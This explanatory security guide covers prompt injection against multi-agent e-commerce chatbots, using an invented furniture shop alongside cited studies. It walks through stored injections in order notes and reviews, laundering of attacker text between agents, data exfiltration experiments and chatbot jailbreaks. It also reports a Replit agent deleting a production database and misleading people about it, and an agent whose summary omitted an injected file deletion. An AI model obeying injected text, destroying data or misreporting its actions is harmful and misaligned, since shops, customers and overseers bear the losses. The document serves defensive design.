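# Securing E-Commerce Chatbots Built from Several AI Agents

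## What these chatbots do and why their agents can be misled

An e-commerce chatbot handles customers' messages about products, orders, returns and payments on a shop's website or app. For years, these chatbots mostly answered questions and passed anything difficult to a person. Many now also find orders, change delivery addresses and send refunds. They do this using agents, which are language models that can call tools and act on the results. Tools are functions such as looking up an order, issuing a refund or sending an email. Shops often divide the work among several agents. These agents can be misled because customers and strangers write much of the text they read, and a language model cannot reliably tell the shop's instructions from text that only looks like instructions.

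### From answering to acting

A field study on Taobao, Alibaba's main marketplace, found that returns, refunds and other after-sales issues made up 56.5% of all service chats (*Generative AI in Action*, 2026).

Alibaba's rule-based customer service chatbot sorted inquiries by type, and human workers following decision trees handled those it could not resolve. In May 2024, Alibaba built a system in which a language model chose the next step and carried it out. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers the system's trial that August, which involved 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Fewer than 10% of the chats were simple enough for the system, and a worker supervised each of those. Chats got shorter, but customers gave lower ratings to the chats that were eligible for the system. Alibaba gave the system to all its service workers the day after the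 trial ended.

Later deployments do more. The Australian retailer Kogan's previous, rule-based bot resolved about 6% of inquiries, according to iTnews' *Kogan taps AI agent to handle customer service*. Its replacement handles ten kinds of request, including order tracking and identity verification, and Kogan has begun using it to assess customers' photos of goods damaged in transit. In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) describe agents that serve a food-delivery platform in seven regions, with tools for order lookup, compensation, refunds and handoff to human staff. They write that such agents now resolve a substantial share of service conversations from start to finish, but give no industry-wide figure.

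Some companies keep an employee between the shopper and the agent. PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports that issuing a discount code at L'Oréal once took an adviser about 15 screens and ten minutes, and now takes a typed prompt. The adviser still decides who gets the code. When the shopper talks to the agent directly, no employee makes that decision unless the builder adds that step.

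Estimates of how many retailers use AI agents vary widely depending on who does the survey. NVIDIA, which sells chips for AI, found agents active at 20% of the retail and consumer-goods organisations it surveyed, with another 21% expecting them within a year. In a survey by the software vendor Fluent Commerce, covered in TechRadar's *Over two-thirds of retailers have already partially deployed AI agents for efficiency*, 70% of retailers were piloting or partly using agents, but only 8% had fully deployed AI across their operations. Gartner (2026) surveyed 199 customer-service leaders and found that their AI spending rose 38% while their overall budgets grew 2%.

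Usage data suggest more modest adoption. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's own models, and The Decoder reports that customer service and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few percent of agents' tool calls, against nearly half for software engineering. These shares probably understate how many shops use agents, since a refund takes a handful of calls and a programming job can take hundreds. None of these percentages separates agents that can move money from agents that only look things up. The named deployments are better evidence that some companies let agents move money, but they don't show that this is typical.

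### Why builders split the work

Builders have practical reasons to divide the work among several agents instead of giving one agent every tool. *EComStage* (2026), a benchmark for shopping agents, breaks the job into recognising what the customer wants, planning a response and executing it, and these stages need different instructions and data. Tiwari and Kumar (2026), in *ShopEase*, go further and give separate components to intent, customer records, conversation memory, policy retrieval and escalation to a person, with a supervisor coordinating them. They argue that a support request may need all of these sources, and that a specialised component can handle each one. Their experiments mostly compare methods of finding the right policy document, so they are weak evidence that a team of agents works better than one well-equipped agent.

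Large retailers have adopted systems built from several AI agents. Fortune (2025) described Walmart's "super agents" as managers that route tasks to more specialised agents. Walmart (2025) says its Customer Support Assistant detects what a customer needs and acts on it, for instance by processing a return.

### A furniture shop with four agents

Consider an invented online furniture shop that receives 10,000 chats a day. Four agents handle them.

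| Agent | Job | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | Reads the customer's message and works out what is wanted | Open an uploaded photo; transfer the chat to human staff |
| Planner | Splits the request into steps, assigns them to other agents and writes the reply | Look up shop policy; assign a task; email the customer |
| Data agent | Turns questions into database queries and reports the answers | Query customers, orders, products and reviews; update contact details and delivery addresses |
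| Payment agent | Moves money | Charge a card; issue a refund; apply a discount |

Many papers call the planner the orchestrator. None of the four agents accesses the database or the card network directly. To use a tool, the model writes a short structured request with the tool's name and values such as an order number and an amount. Ordinary software runs the request and adds the result to the text the model is working from.

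A logged-in customer writes "my lamp arrived broken, refund me" and attaches a photo. The intake agent receives the shop's standing instructions, the message and the photo. It returns a summary: the customer reports a lamp damaged on arrival and wants a refund, and the photo shows a cracked base.

The planner receives that summary and the customer's account number, which the login system supplies. It looks up the policy and finds that the shop refunds damaged goods in full within 30 days of delivery. It then sends the data agent a task in plain English: find this customer's recent order for a lamp, and report the price, the delivery date and any earlier refund.

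The data agent turns the task into a database query, gets back a row from the orders table and reports it as a sentence: order 20718, one table lamp, $89, delivered two days ago, no earlier refund. The planner checks this against the policy and writes to the payment agent, "Refund $89 on order 20718 to the original card; item arrived damaged." The payment agent calls the refund tool with that order number and amount, receives a confirmation and reports success. The planner tells the customer that the money is on its way.

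This sequence follows the rules that *trajectory-judge* (2026) sets out for a retailer's refund agent. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for the item and confirm eligibility before issuing a refund, which must be exactly the authorised amount. Any values it passes to a tool must come from the original goal or an earlier result.

The agents send each other messages in ordinary prose, as agents in real systems do. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) prints one prompt that tells a planner to describe the next step in natural language and not to make tool calls, and another that tells a retail agent to follow the plan it receives. In the lamp case, the payment agent received only one sentence from the planner, without the photo, the policy or the database row.

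An agent's statement that it has done something is poor evidence that it did. When Jiang and colleagues screened old service conversations for training data, they looked for defects such as an agent claiming to have contacted the courier when it had not. In their test environment, a refund exists only if the refund action was executed, whatever the agent has told the customer. An agent's report can be false without an attacker, but an attacker has a motive to make it false in a profitable way.

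### Instructions and data in one stream

Before a language model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The shop's instructions, the customer's message and the results of tool calls all enter the model as one sequence of tokens. The model repeatedly predicts the next token from everything before it. Developers can put markers around the customer's message, but the markers are just more tokens in the same sequence. Training can make a model more likely to follow the shop's instructions, but does not guarantee that it will.

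Prompt injection exploits this with text that a model reads as input but obeys as an instruction, against the operator's wishes. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) traces the name to an analogy with SQL injection, a much older attack on websites. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types in the order-number box straight into a line of SQL, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL instead of a number and change the command the database runs.

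That flaw has a clean repair, the parameterised query. The developer writes the command with a blank in it:

`SELECT status FROM orders WHERE order_id = ?`

The database receives the command and the visitor's entry separately, so it can only compare the entry with stored order numbers and cannot run it as part of the command.

The comparison with SQL injection fails because a language model does not separate instructions from data. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes this argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A database engine treats instructions and data as different kinds of thing, so a defence can enforce the difference, but in a model there is "only ever 'next token'". He says that detecting attacks, training models to prioritise instructions and marking passages as data all try to impose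 a distinction on a technology that does not make it. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way SQL injection can be. Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025) reach a similar view from a database perspective in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*. They argue that fixes to the syntax are enough for SQL because a well-defined parser processes it, whereas a model's response to a passage is probabilistic and hard to inspect.

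The furniture shop should still use parameterised queries, which stop a customer's text from rewriting a database command. However, they don't filter the text that the database returns. If a query returns a product review, the review's words enter the data agent's token sequence along with the rest of its input.

Parameterised queries have no failure rate comparable to a model's, and the difference matters at 10,000 chats a day. If 100 of those chats carry an attack and the model resists 99 of them, one attack still succeeds every day, and the attacker can reuse whatever worked.

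### Who writes the hostile text, and whose powers it borrows

Direct injection comes from the person chatting. At the furniture shop, a customer might word a message to look like a notice from management approving a refund. Indirect injection is hidden in material the agent retrieves. For example, a stranger might put text aimed at the chatbot into a lamp review, which the data agent reads weeks later when somebody else asks whether the lamp is sturdy. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues treat the two as one class of attack, but the distinction matters to a shop because with indirect injection, the customer in the chat may be innocent, and the attacker gets to use that customer's session.

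Summers and colleagues give an example of indirect prompt injection in which a merchant plants a hostile product description. An agent asked only to summarise products reads it and deletes the table of users. Planted text can also be much less obvious. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a task set at an e-commerce support desk, where a user asks for a short status update on a ticket. In a comment on the ticket, the customer says that an employee has promised a full refund and a discount. The comment gives no order, so it is a borderline case of prompt injection. But if the furniture shop's planner mistook such a claim for a record of approval, the payment agent would receive the same sentence as in the honest lamp case.

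Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that is tricked into using its legitimate powers for someone who lacks them. The payment agent, which is allowed to issue refunds, becomes one if a stranger's message leads it to refund another customer's sofa to the stranger's card. David C argues that developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable", so they have to limit the damage that confusion can do.

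Switching to a different agent framework will not remove the problem. Unit 42, the research arm of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, built the same three-agent investment assistant in two popular frameworks and ran the same attacks on both. It traced most of the weaknesses to insecure design, misconfiguration and unsafe tools rather than to either framework. Palo Alto Networks sells products for this market, but this finding does not favour buying them.

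The oldest way to limit the damage from a misled agent is least privilege, which means giving each component only the access its job needs. The furniture shop's data agent has to look up orders and correct addresses, so its database account should not be able to delete tables. David C reports a stricter version from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, since anyone can write a lamp review, an agent that has just read one should be able to do no more than an anonymous reviewer could. A payment agent working from a customer's complaint should be able to refund that customer's own lamp, within policy, and nothing else.

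## Listing what to protect, who attacks and where attacks enter

To match an agent's privileges to the text it has just read, a builder has to know which agents read whose text. A written threat model records this by listing what the shop could lose, who might try to take it, and every place where an outsider's words can reach an agent. The threat model in this section describes the furniture shop before anyone adds defences.

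### What the shop could lose

The payment agent's tools put the shop's money and its customers' money at risk. The data agent could expose every customer's name, address and order history. Because it can also change contact details, an attacker could use it to replace the email address on an account, then often request a new password and lock the owner out.

Stock and prices need protection even though no agent can edit the catalogue. An undeserved discount costs the shop as much as a wrong price, and a changed delivery address can send goods to a thief.

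The planner's email tool also needs protecting, though it is easier to overlook. It sends from the shop's own address, which customers trust, so an attacker who could choose the wording could ask them for their card details. The shop pays its model provider for the tokens its agents read and write, and strangers can run up that bill. The shop may also have to honour a price or refund that the chatbot promises.

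### Who might attack

A dishonest customer has a real account and often a real order, and wants a refund or discount the shop does not owe. This attacker can keep rewording the request and gets a reply each time.

An outsider may instead target another customer to get their goods, account or personal details. A name and order number from a discarded delivery label might be enough to start a convincing conversation.

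Sellers and reviewers can attack without opening a chat. The furniture shop lists some goods from outside sellers, who write their own product descriptions, and anyone with an account can post a review. A seller might plant text that makes the chatbot recommend the seller's lamps over better ones. A malicious reviewer might target the accounts of people who ask about the product.

A compromised supplier is usually an honest company that someone has broken into. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, counts outside models, training data and model add-ons among the things an attacker could tamper with, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. For the furniture shop, the supplier could also be the courier whose tracking updates go into the orders table.

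A shop's chatbot differs from a personal assistant in where the customer belongs on this list. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck by a co-leader of OWASP's work on agents, describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot. An attacker sends an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, Copilot uses the employee's permissions to send earlier emails and attachments to the attacker. The user here is the victim, so a designer can reasonably trust what the user types and distrust everything else.

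At the furniture shop, the user may be the thief. A defence that checks whether each action matches the user's request would have helped the Copilot user, who never asked to send anything, but it would allow a dishonest customer's refund, because the customer did request it. The login shows which account the person is using, but not whether the lamp arrived broken.

### Where their text comes in

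The intake agent reads customers' chat messages and attached photos, as well as email sent to the shop's support address. The data agent reads whatever its queries return, including reviews, sellers' descriptions and customers' delivery notes. It also reads text from manufacturers' websites, because a script crawls them every night and copies specifications into the products table. The shop's search box sends questions such as "which lamps suit a low ceiling" straight to the data agent, which answers on the results page.

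| Rank | Entry point | Who can write there | First agent to read it | Tools within reach | Worst likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chat | Anyone who opens an account | Intake agent | All, through the planner | Repeated false refunds; other customers' records exposed |
| 2 | Search box | Anyone, without logging in | Data agent | Record queries; changes to contact details and addresses | Many customers' records exposed; stolen accounts |
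| 3 | Reviews and sellers' descriptions | Account holders and outside sellers | Data agent | Its own, and the rest through the planner | Harm to every customer who asks about the product |
| 4 | Email | Anyone, under any name | Intake agent | All, through the planner | An outsider takes over a customer's account |
| 5 | Crawled pages | Whoever runs or breaks into a manufacturer's site | Data agent | Its own, and the rest through the planner | As for reviews |
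| 6 | Order notes | The customer placing the order | Data agent | Its own, and the rest through the planner | A false refund |
| 7 | Uploaded photos | The customer in the chat | Intake agent | All, through the planner | A false refund |

An attacker can reach every tool from six of the seven entry points in the table, because the planner acts on what the intake agent and the data agent report. Tool access therefore barely affects the ranking, which depends mostly on how easily an attacker can write to an entry point, how often they can retry, and how many people one attempt can hurt.

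Chat comes first because an account is free to open and each reply shows the attacker how close the last attempt came. Failed attempts are also hard to notice among 10,000 chats a day. Text typed into the search box cannot reach the payment agent, but the box requires no login, and no other agent stands between that text and the customer records. Leaked addresses also cannot be recalled, unlike a mistaken refund, which the shop can sometimes recover.

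An attacker who posts a hostile review has to wait for someone to ask about the product and may never see the result, but one review can affect every customer who asks. A stricter login would not help, because those customers have all logged in properly. An attack by email reaches one victim at a time, and it would rank lower if the shop verified senders. Crawled pages have the same reach as reviews, but the attacker first needs control of a site that the shop copies.

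Order notes and photos rank last because they mostly reappear in the session of the person who submitted them, who could have typed the same thing into the chat. A photo can also mislead without containing any text, for example by showing a broken lamp that belongs to someone else.

This ranking is a judgement, and it doesn't account for how often each route succeeds. The next section gives measured rates. The ranking also applies only to the present design. If the shop gave the search box a separate agent that could read only the products table, and kept outsiders' text out of that table, search would fall from second place to last.

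### A search box with weaker filtering than the chat

Builders may overlook product search as a way for attackers to reach an agent. In March 2026, researchers at the security company Rein Security examined a major retailer's shopping assistant. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*, the retailer appeared to use a classifier to keep conversations on shopping, but filtered its search field less strictly than its chat. Text typed into search could get past the classifier. The assistant's product comparison feature was another way in, because it fetched pages from outside websites.

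The researchers say they combined these weaknesses to obtain hidden instructions and details of the assistant's tools, and eventually to run their own code on the system behind the assistant. They used the same public app as any shopper, and say they touched no user data except their own test session. Rein told the retailer about the flaws on 13 March and said they were still open when it published its report on 16 July.

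Outsiders cannot easily check this vendor's report because Rein withheld the retailer's name, citing legal reasons. Rein also has a commercial interest in its researchers' argument that gateways, which inspect the text entering and leaving a model, do not protect agents well enough. Rein Security's *Rein Enables The Next Wave of Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) advertises a product that monitors agents without a gateway.

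The claim about running code deserves more caution than the claim about search. Readers can accept the search claim without relying on Rein, because a filter on one input does nothing for another. The furniture shop can close that gap by applying the same checks to every entry point in the table. It should also limit what the data agent can do when a question comes from search, since the filter will miss some attacks wherever the shop installs it.

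### Harm that needs no tool

A chatbot can cost a company money without calling any tools. In late 2023, according to Fast Company, a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, got its sales bot to agree to sell a $76,000 Tahoe for one dollar. The visitor did this by telling the bot to agree with everything.

Nobody tricked the chatbot in the Air Canada case. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death, and the airline's chatbot suggested that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare retroactively. Airline employees later said that they could not. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). According to Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability*, the tribunal member wrote that the airline was in effect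 treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and rejected that defence. Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man* explains that the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt received $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

The Air Canada case should worry a shop more than the one-dollar car, even though a small-claims ruling in one Canadian province does not bind courts elsewhere. Moffatt had good reason to believe the chatbot, whereas someone who has just talked a bot into an absurd price would struggle to claim the same. The furniture shop would face a similar problem if its planner told honest customers they had 90 days to return damaged goods when the policy allows 30. Each mistake might cost $89, and the planner could repeat it many times a day. The shop can reduce this risk by having ordinary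 code copy prices and deadlines from its records into replies, so that the model never has to generate them.

Other visitors want to use the model itself. Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, runs on a general-purpose language model, and between late 2025 and early 2026 users got it to answer questions unrelated to shopping. Fast Company describes one exchange in which Rufus refused to help find a basic item of clothing and then listed places to obtain dangerous chemicals. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken* reports mixed results. Rufus discussed computer processors on the first attempt but broke off partway through an answer about whether AI was a financial bubble, and the outlet's other attempts failed. The security vendor Lasso Security notes that the company pays for the processing whenever its assistant answers such questions.

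Some stories of this kind are doubtful. In spring 2026, posts claiming that McDonald's support bot would debug computer code spread widely, all using the same image as proof. An unnamed source told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit and that the screenshots were believed to be fake. The article includes no public statement from McDonald's confirming this.

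The evidence about Chipotle's bot, Pepper, is contradictory. A company spokesperson said that a similar post was Photoshopped and that Pepper could not write code. But Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that one developer worked out how the bot's chat service communicated with its server, and another connected it to a coding program. According to Gizmodo, Chipotle then changed the service to stop this. The second developer also published instructions for doing the same to other companies' bots.

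A shop should not count on the law to deter this. Legal experts told Gizmodo that using a free public chatbot for off-topic work was unlikely to break the main US computer-crime statute, although advertising a method for others to copy could be riskier. Limiting the number of requests each account or device can make is more dependable because it works even when the model answers questions it should refuse.

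### Checking the model against OWASP's lists

OWASP publishes one list of security risks for applications built on language models and another for agents. A builder can use them to check a threat model for gaps. The table shows the August 2026 edition of the language-model list, in the order SC Media reports, beside the agent list. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the agent list in December 2025.

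| Number | Language-model applications | Agentic applications |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Identity and privilege abuse |
| 4 | Supply chain | Agentic supply chain |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Unexpected code execution |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Memory and context poisoning |
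| 7 | Misinformation | Insecure communication between agents |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Cascading failures |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Human-agent trust exploitation |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Rogue agents |

The language-model list is ranked using both expert opinion and records of real incidents, which do not always agree. Prompt injection would not make the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to stop it, so few successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if these attacks were rare.

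Excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job needs, rose from sixth to third. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells security for AI agents, says in the announcement by OWASP (2026) that expert judgement and the incident record match most clearly on this risk. Misinformation ranks seventh but is one of the leading risks by number of incidents. The furniture shop may therefore see wrong promises more often than theft, though a single theft could cost it more.

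The threat table and the cases above already cover the top three entries in each column, as well as runaway costs and misinformation. Several of the other entries add to the furniture shop's threat model.

Hidden context includes the standing instructions and tool descriptions that the shop gives its agents. OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders will find them, as Rein's researchers say they did. The furniture shop should therefore keep passwords and discount codes out of its instructions. A refund limit can appear there, but ordinary code must also enforce it.

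Vector and embedding weaknesses matter if the planner searches shop policies by meaning instead of by exact words. Such a search compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a passage means. If outsiders can add documents to the policy collection, the search may return a planted one in place of the real policy, so only named staff should be able to edit the collection.

Improper output handling means passing a model's text to other software without checking it. Suppose a review contains web code and the planner quotes the review in its reply. If the shop's site inserts the reply into the page as HTML, the customer's browser may run the code. The site should display all agent output as plain text.

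The table lists only agents, but human staff also read untrusted text. When the intake agent transfers a chat, a staff member may decide on a refund from a summary shaped by the customer's wording. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a finance employee who approves a fraudulent transfer after an assistant wrongly reports that the payment has met policy requirements. Staff at the furniture shop should see the order record and the customer's original message alongside the summary.

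The shop's agents keep no memory between chats. If the shop added memory, a customer could poison it with a false statement in one conversation and benefit weeks later. Training a model on old chats carries a similar risk, since customers wrote half of the text. Either change would require a new row in the table.

The agents also exchange plain-language messages with no proof of who sent them. An attacker inside the shop's network could send the payment agent a message that appeared to come from the planner. Digital signatures would expose the forgery, but they would not help if the real planner had been misled, because it would sign the bad instruction.

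An agent can go rogue without an attacker. Sotiropoulos cites an incident at the coding company Replit in which an agent invented a maintenance task, deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it. The furniture shop's data agent could make the same kind of mistake, and least privilege on its database account would stop it whether an attack or an error caused it.

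## How one malicious input travels from agent to agent

Order notes rank near the bottom of the furniture shop's threat table, but they are a good example of how a malicious input travels between agents. A note can trigger a payment only after the data agent and the planner have both passed it on, and its form changes each time.

### A false approval in an order note

A customer orders a $1,200 sofa. In the box for delivery instructions, the customer types a line that looks like a staff comment and claims that a manager has approved a full refund. The shop saves the line with the order, creating a stored injection, which is hostile text that stays in the shop's records until an agent reads it. The shop could have stopped the attack here by replacing the box with a short list of delivery options, but honest customers could then no longer give specific directions, such as where to find the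 side door.

A week after delivery, the customer opens a chat and asks whether anything is outstanding on the order. The intake agent sees a harmless question and tells the planner that the customer wants an update. No check on the chat message would catch the attack, because the message doesn't contain the hostile text.

The planner asks the data agent about the order, and the data agent's query returns the whole row, including the delivery note. The model reads the note alongside the price and the delivery date, and it seems to answer the planner's question. So the data agent reports that the sofa arrived a week ago and that a manager has approved a full refund, which hasn't been paid yet. The query could have left out the note, which a status update doesn't need. Better still, the shop could record approvals in a column that only staff can edit, and have the data agent report what that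 column contains.

The planner receives this report from one of the shop's own agents, and it no longer mentions a delivery note, so the planner has no sign that the customer wrote part of it. Shop policy lets managers approve refunds, and an unpaid refund counts as outstanding. The planner tells the payment agent to refund $1,200 to the original card because of the reported manager approval. If the planner had been required to check the staff-only column for every approval, it would have found no approval for this refund.

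As with the broken lamp, the payment agent gets one sentence and has nothing to compare it with, and its job is to pay approved refunds. The last defence is a server-side check, a rule that ordinary code behind the tool enforces whatever the model outputs. The code would check the staff-only column for the manager's approval, find none and block the payment.

The server-side check is the most dependable of these because it works however the false approval arrived. Leaving delivery notes out of a query doesn't stop the same claim from arriving in an email. The earlier checks still matter because without them the planner could promise the customer the refund.

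### How an outsider's words gain authority

An agent that receives a report usually can't tell which parts of it came from outside the company. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, called this laundering, because the attacker's request ends up looking like a trusted agent's output. They tested three open-source frameworks for building teams of agents, using models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In their main test, a hostile web page imitated an error message. The agent reading the page reported the error, and the planner tried to fix it by calling an agent that could run code. The attacker's code ran in 45% to 64% of attempts, depending on the framework and planner. Older injection texts, which only gave an agent new orders, succeeded at most 1% of the time.

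False errors work as an attack because a useful planner responds to errors. At the furniture shop, a note that looked like a failed refund record could lead the planner to call the payment agent even though the customer had only asked for a delivery date.

A chat user can also steer the planner directly. Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* describes tests on Amazon Bedrock, a service for running agents. As ordinary users, the researchers got a demonstration app to describe its agents, then worded a message so that the planner forwarded it unchanged to the agent for solar panels. That agent used its support-ticket tool to file a false refund request. Amazon's built-in filter for prompt attacks stopped every attack the researchers demonstrated, but they had to turn it on first.

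A malicious instruction can pass between agents even when each one has its own defence. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave each of three agents a defence that keeps retrieved text away from the model choosing that agent's actions. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the planner worked as normal, but the planner pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as instructions and sent the email.

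Malicious input can be harder to catch after one agent paraphrases it for another, because the paraphrase may leave out signs of forgery. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, planted forged records in a store of files about invented facts. A careful reader could spot each forgery because it was older than the record it claimed to correct and lacked a reference line that every genuine record had. In one test with five forged documents, when Claude Opus 5 read the files itself, it pointed out the missing line in all 180 trials and accepted the false claim once. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 read the files and reported back, only 96 of its 180 reports mentioned the problem, and Opus 5 accepted the false claim 75 times. Missing warnings don't explain all of those failures, since Opus 5 accepted the claim in 21 of the 96 trials where the report included the warning.

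The attacker also gains permissions as the input passes from agent to agent. Neither the customer who wrote the sofa note nor the data agent can issue a refund, but the payment agent can. Least privilege on the data agent therefore doesn't prevent the theft, because the data agent only has to report something that the planner acts on. The payment agent then acts as a confused deputy, using its own authority to issue the refund for the attacker.

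Adding a second agent to check the first gives little protection if both read the same text. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* describes a 2026 test run in which a web page contained an instruction to delete a file. One agent fetched the page and deleted the file. The planner sent another agent to verify the result, and that agent carried out the same instruction. The planner's final answer summarised the page without mentioning the deletion.

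### What an extra agent is worth

A chain of agents might seem safe because an attack has to get past all of them. Suppose that the data agent, the planner and the payment agent each fail against 30% of hostile notes, and that their failures are independent. The chance that all three fail is:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%

The sofa note shows why independence is a poor assumption. The planner never sees the note that the data agent saw. It sees the data agent's paraphrase, which is more convincing. If that paraphrase raises the failure rate of the planner and the payment agent to 90%, the result is:

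0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.243, or about 24%

Out of 100 hostile notes a day, about 24 would then succeed instead of about three. A single agent with a 30% failure rate would let through 30, so the two extra agents would stop only about six more.

Even 90% may be too low. In another experiment, Wang and Mannby had an attacker mislead one agent, which reported its conclusion to a second agent that wrote the final answer. When the first agent was wrong, the second repeated the error in 751 of 757 cases, or 99%. The second agent had only the report to go on. When the researchers also gave it the original record, it made no errors in 780 trials. An extra agent reduces the risk if it has independent evidence to check, but the furniture shop's payment agent has none.

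### A data leak despite access controls

In *OMNI-LEAK* (February 2026), Naik, Culligan and colleagues tested a full chain of this kind. Their system had a planner, an SQL agent that queried a staff database, and a notification agent that sent emails. The database had a public table and a private one containing social security numbers. Access controls let the SQL agent read the private table only when the person asking had permission.

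The attacker had no such permission, but could plant text in the public table. The text took effect when a privileged employee asked a harmless question, such as which department a colleague worked in. The SQL agent read the planted text, used the employee's permission to fetch the private numbers, and reported to the planner that the numbers had to be emailed to a certain address. The planner passed this on and the notification agent sent the email, all while the access controls worked as designed.

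The researchers wrote ten attacks in two versions, one for an attacker who knew how the database was organised and one for an attacker who did not. They combined these with five harmless questions and three database sizes and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 runs per model. A run counted as a leak only if the correct data reached the attacker's address. The table shows the expected number of employee queries per leak, and the ranges cover the three database sizes.

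| Model used for all agents | Attacker knows the database layout | Attacker does not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 on the smallest database; no leaks on the others | No leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks |

The paper's appendix lists one GPT-4.1 mini result as 13 instead of 9, which doesn't affect the conclusion. Hiding the database layout helped somewhat, but three of the five models still leaked regularly.

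Claude Sonnet 4 did leak data when the attacker had a different goal. In a version without the notification agent, the attack tried to copy the private numbers into the public table, and the model leaked them in about one of every ten queries when the attacker knew the layout. Naik and colleagues suspect that training against phishing had made the model wary of unfamiliar email addresses, but they did not test this.

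The researchers also mixed the strongest and weakest models. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner and GPT-4.1 mini in the other roles, the system leaked once every 6 to 16 queries, not much better than GPT-4.1 mini on its own. The researchers explain that GPT-4.1 mini paraphrased the planted instruction in a way that hid its purpose, so nothing suspicious reached the stronger planner. With the roles reversed, four of the six test settings produced no leaks, and the worst produced one per 84 queries.

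The o4-mini result amounts to one leak in 3,000 runs. According to the paper, even a rate of 1 in 500 could leak data within five days at a company of 100 people. That estimate holds if each person makes about one query a day that retrieves the planted text. The furniture shop would reach 500 such queries in the same five days if 1% of its 10,000 daily chats retrieved a hostile review. The shop is also easier to attack because its data agent can read every customer's records no matter who is asking, so an attacker would not have to wait for a privileged employee to make a query.

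### Fourteen routes and four defences

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tried to cover all the ways into such a system. They built a team of six agents that analysed financial documents and listed 14 routes for an injection. They tried 50 attack texts on each route with three models and reported the result for whichever model did worst. They then added four defences:

- **Message signing:** each message between agents carries a cryptographic signature and a list of the agents that contributed to it.
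- **Sanitising:** software checks the format and length of everything entering or leaving an agent, and a classifier looks for instructions in it.
- **Limited tools:** each agent can call only the tools for its own role.
- **Anomaly detection:** a monitor looks for unusual patterns in the messages between agents.

| Where the injection enters | Routes | Success with written instructions as the only defence | Success with the best single defence | Success with all four |
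|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 3 | 19% | 8.4% (sanitising) | 3.8% |
| Tool results | 4 | 43% | 9.5% (sanitising) | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% | 2.8% (signing) | 1.2% |
| The planner's coordination | 3 | 28% | 4.5% (anomaly detection) | 3.4% |

Injections in tool results initially succeeded more than twice as often as those in users' messages, which supports the furniture shop's concern about stored text. However, all three models tested (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) are old. Paul and Nandy refined their attack texts to get past the agents' written instructions, but not to get past the four new defences. They acknowledge that an adaptive attack, one revised in response to a particular defence, might do better.

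Some of the arithmetic is also wrong or unexplained. The paper gives an overall success rate of 31.2% before the defences and 4.2% after. Averaging the four categories, weighted by their number of routes, reproduces the first figure but gives about 3.2% for the second, so the error makes the defences look worse than they were. A more serious problem is that four routes with 50 attack texts each make 200 attempts, and 2.8% of 200 is 5.6 successes, which is not a whole number. Either the paper leaves out some of its runs or the figure is wrong, so the result for message signing needs caution.

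Signing may also work less well than that, because a signature proves who sent a message, not that its content is safe. In one of the paper's routes, a compromised agent puts hostile instructions in its own output, which it would sign as usual. The data agent would likewise sign its false report about the sofa. The list of contributors might help, but only if it recorded that a customer's text had gone into the report and the planner then treated the report differently.

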